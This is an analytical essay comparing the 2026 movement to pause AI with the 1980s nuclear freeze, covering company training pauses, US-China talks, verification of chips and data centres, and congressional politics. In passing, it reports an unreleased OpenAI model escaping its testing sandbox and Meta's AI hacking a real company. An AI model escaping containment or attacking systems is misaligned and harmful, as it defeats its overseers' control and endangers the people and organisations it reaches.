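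Da Rui and Fournes see this as a reason to organise. In their view, experts have already made the case to politicians, who will act only when enough voters care. They think an agreement would also need technical preparation, agreement among experts and officials, and political will in several major powers, and that it would probably take a crisis to make one possible. They call the claim that a pause is impossible self-fulfilling, because people who believe it do not try. That may be part of the problem, but it does not explain why governments that see a military or economic advantage in AI would give it up.

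### The companies slow down

Several companies slowed down in the second half of 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company was testing it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that by August OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. A WeMove Europe petition that month said that Meta's AI had hacked a real company, and called it the third such incident in a few weeks.

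In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) compared the moment to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He conceded that the comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. He mentioned a White House plan to vet advanced models before wide release, and a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a body to test models across the industry. People were also talking about "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the most advanced work without stopping it completely.

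Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used that phrase in a September essay. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies and asked for coordination within the industry and between governments. OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most powerful models that month. At the end of September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so it constrains companies about as much as their own scaling policies did.

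On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company had decided that its next generation of models needed better security and closer agreement with human values than it could yet provide. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay.

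Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety-related work, had fixed over 18,000 internal security problems, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued.

The six-week delay was close to what Anthropic's pledge would have required, though the company had dropped the pledge nine months earlier. The delay is evidence against critics' expectation that Anthropic would do nothing to interfere with its business, particularly since it had gone public only eleven days before. But six weeks is short, and Anthropic alone will decide whether it has done enough. OpenAI's August pause likewise followed an escape rather than a planned test at a capability threshold.

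Amodei also argued that voluntary measures were not enough and that only a law could make every company comply. He wanted companies to assess risks before each new training run and before releasing a model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous.

OpenAI responded the same day by proposing a limit on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. According to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), the limit would rise as safety techniques improved, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. The company said that its September pause had weakened its position against competitors. It also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future to do so.

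### Support for both

By then the heads of two leading companies were asking for legal limits, and some campaigners were asking for pauses that would end when companies met a safety standard. WeMove Europe's petition would let companies resume development once they had satisfied independent evaluators, and OpenAI would let them cross a capability threshold once they had shown adequate safeguards. But the petition would halt dangerous systems now, while OpenAI would stop at a limit it has not yet defined.

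Hubinger, Christiano and Karnofsky supported scaling policies in 2023 partly because the policies could lead to a pause. By the end of 2026, Amodei held a similar position, combining a company's own rules and delays with a demand for legislation. All four accepted that AI development would continue for the time being and tried to set limits on it, an approach known as managed competition.

PauseAI and Anthropic even agree that pausing unilaterally is, in Da Rui and Fournes's words, "no long-term answer", which is the point Anthropic used to justify dropping its pledge. Da Rui and Fournes say they would exchange a pause for a better instrument, and they conclude that campaigners must work for a treaty. Anthropic concluded that it should keep building while recommending rules for everyone. A treaty could take years, so the practical disagreement is over what a company should do in the meantime.

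The company pauses did not satisfy the protesters. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* describes a march of hundreds of people through London in November with Pause AI UK. One of them wanted an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems. In San Francisco, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters to ask for a US-Chinese treaty banning the development of superintelligence, according to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*. One protester, a former software engineer, said OpenAI would take the lead if Anthropic alone slowed down, and China would if the United States alone did. In May, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founders believe superintelligence would probably kill everyone, had proposed a draft agreement modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

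Other organisations were joining the campaign. In March, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several Christian groups. A group called Irreplaceable planned a walkout across the United States for 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* page lists National Nurses United, Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, among the partners. Such allies could bring many more people than PauseAI has, though some are likely to care more about jobs or data centres than about extinction. Da Rui and Fournes worry that a mass movement could drift towards such other concerns, and say they have designed PauseAI to prevent this.

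### Washington and Beijing

A treaty would need the American and Chinese governments to take part, and in 2026 they began to talk about the dangers of AI. In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. The channel is for urgent messages about incidents, and in November the two governments were still working out its details.

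Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would restrict how armed forces use AI, but not how capable AI systems become. The two countries were still quarrelling over American restrictions on advanced AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

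Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Trump said the technology needed care but that the United States would not allow any "globalist" regulation to control or stifle it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Eleven days later Amodei published his request for a federal law.

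## How far the comparison between the freeze and an AI pause holds

In 2026 people campaigning against AI development began to use the nuclear freeze as their model. *Freeze AI!*, a September essay in The Nation adapted from a book by Garrison Lovely, presents the freeze as proof that "a simple, bilateral demand" can move powerful governments if enough people back it. Irreplaceable used the word "freeze" in the slogan for its October walkout. In the conservative National Review, *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (Rothman, 2026) makes the same comparison as a criticism, and recalls that the columnist Charles Krauthammer called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

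Lovely compares the two movements and the experts they challenged. He likens AI insiders to the "nuclear priesthood" that Randy Kehler accused of monopolising nuclear policy, and says people don't need to know linear algebra to object to what AI companies are doing.

By inference, the comparison also extends to the arguments on each side. Forsberg and PauseAI both asked for a halt that anyone could understand. The SALT negotiators and AI companies with scaling policies both accepted that the race would go on, and they wrote limits that only specialists could fully judge. Critics of both sets of limits complained that they made the race respectable. Forsberg thought SALT II's ceilings fitted the weapons each side already planned to build, and Campos objected to the word "responsible". Defenders of the limits answered that a halt was unachievable and that asking for one took effort away from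 negotiating limits. Lewis called the freeze "simple, appealing, and wrong" in 1983, and opponents of an AI pause could say the same today.

Lovely also argues that the freeze helped make possible outcomes that had recently seemed absurd, so nobody should dismiss an AI treaty as unrealistic. He is right that few people in 1982 expected a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles. But it took a new Soviet leader to get one, and campaigners cannot plan for a change of leadership like that.

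### A lead instead of parity

Forsberg could tell both governments that they would lose nothing by stopping, because their forces were roughly equal. But American AI developers are ahead of Chinese ones, by about seven months according to Finke, and Moscow refused a freeze in 1964, when it was behind.

Which country gains from an AI pause depends on what is paused. If the United States and China both stopped adding computing power, the country with more advanced chips would keep its advantage, and American export controls are meant to ensure that this is the United States. China might see such an offer the way the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises a study which concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American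 dominance. According to the study, AI proposals that lock in one country's lead will also look unfair to its rivals.

Unlike a halt, a common ceiling on the size of training runs would make developers already at the ceiling wait while others caught up. If governments set it at the level of the best American models, Chinese developers might reach it in about seven months. Beijing would therefore have more reason to sign than under a halt, and Washington less. In 1982 neither a halt nor an equal ceiling would have favoured either side by much.

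All this assumes the lead is worth having. A missile mainly threatens the other side, but people who fear superintelligence think it would endanger its maker as much as anyone. If they are right, building it seven months early is no advantage, and parity hardly matters. But governments would have to believe this. Hatz describes a similar argument that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. On that view, the major powers are unlikely to agree on AI until they share an idea of what would make it stable. Pause campaigners therefore have to prove that superintelligence is dangerous, while Forsberg could mostly take the danger of nuclear weapons for granted.

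Moscow formally proposed a freeze in 1983, whatever its motives. Beijing has said much less about stopping AI. Neither Xi's call in Shenzhen for human control of the technology nor his agreement with Trump on military decisions would stop a company from training a larger model. The protesters in San Francisco wanted a treaty that would prevent such training. Their organisers had announced rallies in about 20 cities, according to enikos.gr. An endorsement from Beijing could also hurt their cause at home. Reagan used Moscow's support against the freeze campaign, and Americans who see AI as a contest with China would probably use Beijing's support in the same way.

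### What outsiders can see

| What an agreement might limit | What outsiders can observe | Nearest counterpart in 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Output of a few suppliers; later resale is harder to follow | Uranium and plutonium |
| Large data centres | Buildings and power supply, but not what the chips are computing | Missile plants |
| Algorithms and training methods | Very little, unless someone publishes or talks | Weapons design in laboratories |
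| Dangerous abilities of a finished model | Test results that experts interpret differently | None that is close |

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains the problem in the last row. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check for themselves. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No instrument gives such a reading for an AI system. Researchers are trying to work out how models function internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

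A pause would require checking whether anyone is training a large model at all, which is an easier question. The chips matter most for this. Hatz finds that several proposals treat chips as the counterpart of fissile material, because governments can control a few points in the supply chain. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, also argues that stopping AI is possible but requires targeting the chips. Krueger is an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and founded Evitable, one of the groups behind the October walkout.

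Large data centres are also hard to hide. A gigawatt site uses about as much electricity as a big nuclear reactor produces, and its construction is visible from satellites. But Forsberg's best argument about verification, that any operating missile plant would be a violation, does not apply to data centres, because companies use the same chips to train new models and to run existing ones for customers. Dual-capable aircraft posed the same problem on a much smaller scale. A ban on building new data centres would be fairly easy to check from outside, but a ban on training in existing ones would need inspectors or monitoring equipment inside. Finke mentions proposals to give each government keys that could shut down the other's AI infrastructure, but he does not assume that anyone will build such a system.

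Chips are also easier to move than missile silos. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major customer of the chip maker Nvidia, helped supply restricted chips to China. If the allegations are true, controls on sales did not keep those chips out of China.

Algorithms are the hardest to control. Hatz discusses Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite its security. Ord expects key AI ideas to leak at a similar rate, even from laboratories guarded as closely as Los Alamos. Such leaks might expose a secret project, but they would also spread the methods a pause is meant to hold back.

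Supporters of the freeze could accept imperfect checks because a few hundred hidden warheads would barely have changed the balance. An AI pause might not have that margin, because if one superintelligent system could cause a catastrophe, a single undetected training run could defeat the pause's purpose. The pause would then need stricter verification than the freeze did, even though inspectors would have less to measure. The size of a frontier training run would make it harder to hide, since it takes a great many chips and a large staff, any of whom might reveal it. But as algorithms improve, developers need fewer chips for the same result, so this protection would weaken over time.

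### Company promises and expert opinion

SALT II never came into force, but for several years both governments observed it, each promising to do so as long as the other did. Each side had satellites to check. A company that adopts a scaling policy makes a promise to the public, judges its own compliance and can rewrite the terms, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The complaint that limits legitimise the race is therefore stronger against scaling policies than it was against SALT.

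The objection that a halt distracts from achievable limits is also weaker in the case of AI. In 1982 the specialists had a signed treaty to protect. A pause campaign has no such AI treaty to endanger, though California and New York have laws that drew on the companies' policies. On the other hand, a company can slow down without waiting for a treaty, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026.

Fujimoto and Benz, citing Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison, also note that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead AI development. Washington could stop its missile programmes by refusing to fund them, but it would need a law to stop Anthropic or OpenAI, and the industry can campaign against such a law. According to HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), the two biggest networks of AI political committees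 spent $50.7 million on that year's primaries, then largely withdrew once they saw how the public felt about AI.

In 1982 the specialists who backed a freeze were mostly academics and former officials, while the officials running the weapons programmes opposed it. In 2026 many of the people asking for a slowdown build the technology themselves. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* reports that thousands of AI company employees signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort, far more insiders than the twenty endorsers on the Federation of American Scientists' list. The heads of two leading companies also want legal limits.

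The employees, however, asked for work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This is closer to Garwin's two years of studies than to Forsberg's Call. Jackson and Warner used the word "freeze" for a plan that let building continue, and "pacing" could similarly turn the demand for a pause into a plan that lets development continue. Campaigners may find it harder to argue with experts who share their fears and offer to manage the problem than with officials who deny it exists.

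Some insiders also fund the protests. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* describes a British group that disrupts industry events and has an anonymous backer who works in AI. Several other campaigns get money from people in technology.

AI experts also disagree about more than the nuclear specialists did. Neither the Heritage Foundation nor Forsberg disputed what a warhead would do to a city, while AI researchers still disagree about whether their systems could cause a catastrophe at all.

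### What happens when a pause ends

Garwin's warning about a freeze with a deadline also applies to AI developers. Finke writes that if they spent a fixed-term pause preparing for its end, governments might have to restrict those preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. Companies would also know from the deadline when to concentrate their lobbying.

Suppose again that developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year. By this rough calculation, each would grow ninefold in two years, and a combined 81-fold gain could build up.

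Now suppose that governments cap the computing power used for training, but developers keep improving their algorithms and buying chips. After two years they would have only the ninefold gain from better algorithms. Once the cap expired, they could use the stored chips in their next training run and gain the other factor of nine at once, which is a full year's normal progress. This probably overstates their progress, because researchers learn about algorithms partly from large training runs, which the cap would prevent.

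Some campaigners also want to stop new hardware from being built. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban data centre construction until Congress passes "comprehensive AI legislation", according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Developers would have to build the missing capacity after the ban ended. Finke's figures suggest this would take four months to a year for a large site, so the ban would spread out the jump but not remove it.

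The other answer is to end the pause when a condition is met rather than on a fixed date. PauseAI's condition is that people know how to keep superintelligent systems under control. But Finke points out that companies would work to satisfy any formal condition, whatever its purpose. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is vulnerable to this, because companies short of data centres would have good reason to press for a quick, weak law that counted as comprehensive. PauseAI's condition would be harder to satisfy on paper, but governments would also find it harder to agree that anyone had met it.

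A later bill would cap the training itself. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that it would pause systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations until a federal safety review was running, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a system trained just under that limit would be as capable as one that takes nine times as many operations today. Congress would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capabilities steady.

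An AI pause would also face pressure that a nuclear freeze would not. The MX missile had no civilian users, but AI has hundreds of millions of users, as well as large investors. They would lose something with each year of a pause and would want it to end.

### Polls, votes and Congress

More than 70 per cent of Americans supported a bilateral freeze in the early 1980s. Public opinion on AI is wary but less specific. In an NBC survey cited by Understanding AI, 26 per cent had a positive impression of AI and 46 per cent had a negative one. These figures measure feelings about AI, and people can dislike a technology without wanting to halt it.

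Lau and colleagues write that in November 2026 more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Days earlier, HR News had reported that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. Both can be true, since someone may call an issue important when a pollster names it and still put prices first. Nuclear war also ranked low among people's priorities for most of the freeze campaign. In The Nation, Lovely notes that 24 per cent of people named it as the country's most important problem in December 1983, nearly four times as many as in July. That poll followed the broadcast of *The Day After* and came seven months after the House voted on the freeze.

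Krueger argues that the midterm voters wanted a pause on AI itself and were not really voting about data centres. The local ballot results give this limited support. Of roughly 45 measures on data centres, Landes counts about 33 restrictive ones that passed, and says voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. In 1982, by contrast, people voted directly on the freeze.

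The Democrats won both houses of Congress in that election. On 17 November, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres, as News From The States' *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reported. Meanwhile, according to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special committee on AI because it would reduce their powers.

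The freeze campaign learned that members of Congress will support a principle more readily than a measure that stops something. More than 50 members who had voted for the freeze in May 1983 backed the MX missile later that month. A data centre moratorium is more like the MX vote, because it would halt projects in members' districts. Trump has said he will not let regulation stifle AI, and the 56 Democratic senators are 11 short of the 67 needed to override a veto.

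Lovely draws another warning from 1984. Kehler came to regret the campaign's alliance with politicians who had backed it only because they disliked Reagan, and the issue became partisan. AI has critics in both parties, including the Republicans Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis, but the most prominent bills come from the left. The critics also want different things. Understanding AI points out that some opponents of the industry dismiss talk of extinction as company hype, so they may not stay in a coalition built around the risk of extinction.

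The AI protests are still tiny compared with the freeze protests of 1982. In February 2026 a little over 300 people marched through London, Yeni Şafak reports, and hundreds marched again in November. But the freeze campaign went from its first national conference to a rally of between half a million and a million people in fifteen months, and frightening remarks from officials helped it grow. Frightening news has helped PauseAI too. Formosa Deportiva reports that about 100 volunteers a week joined after the attack on the Hugging Face website, and 681 joined in the week that an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone.

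### The case against nuclear analogies

Many scholars doubt that nuclear history is any guide to AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on that history and collected the main objections. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is a general-purpose technology spreading through the whole economy. It is digital and hard to detect, companies do much of the research, experts dispute the risks, and nobody knows how fast it will develop.

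The Washington Free Beacon disputes the nuclear precedent. It notes that five countries had nuclear weapons when the NPT began and four more have acquired them since, and it credits American protection of allies with preventing more. This is a reasonable warning against relying on a treaty alone. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before it tested a bomb. Their arsenals show that a treaty cannot bind countries that stay outside or leave, which is a different problem from members cheating undetected. Countries outside an agreement would matter for AI if one of them could catch up while the United States and China paused.

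Hatz thinks the critics overlook how people use the comparison. Even if AI is very different from a bomb, the comparison can supply concepts and help people identify policies that are likely to fail. Hatz adds that it can make ambitious proposals respectable. That last use deserves some caution, because the most ambitious nuclear proposals, such as the Baruch Plan, mostly failed.

The freeze lessons that depend on hardware apply poorly to AI. A loosely verified freeze might have worked because missile plants had only one purpose and a few extra warheads hardly mattered. AI hardware has other uses, and even a small violation could matter. Lessons about how governments and legislators behave are more likely to apply, because they do not depend on the weapon. For example, a country that is behind in either missiles or AI will be suspicious of an offer to stop.

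The objection about AI's speed could help either side. Kissinger and Allison think AI is advancing too quickly for slow negotiations, and SALT II took more than six years to negotiate. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, and discuss confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without limiting what anyone may build. The US-Chinese channel for AI incidents is a small step of this kind.

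If detailed limits would be out of date before anyone signed them, that is also an argument for stopping before negotiating. The Federation of American Scientists proposed a "negotiator's pause" in 1982 for much the same reason, since both sides would otherwise keep building during the talks. Its plan relied on satellites to watch missile bases. A quick AI pause, by contrast, would have to begin before either government had a reliable way to monitor activity in the other's data centres.
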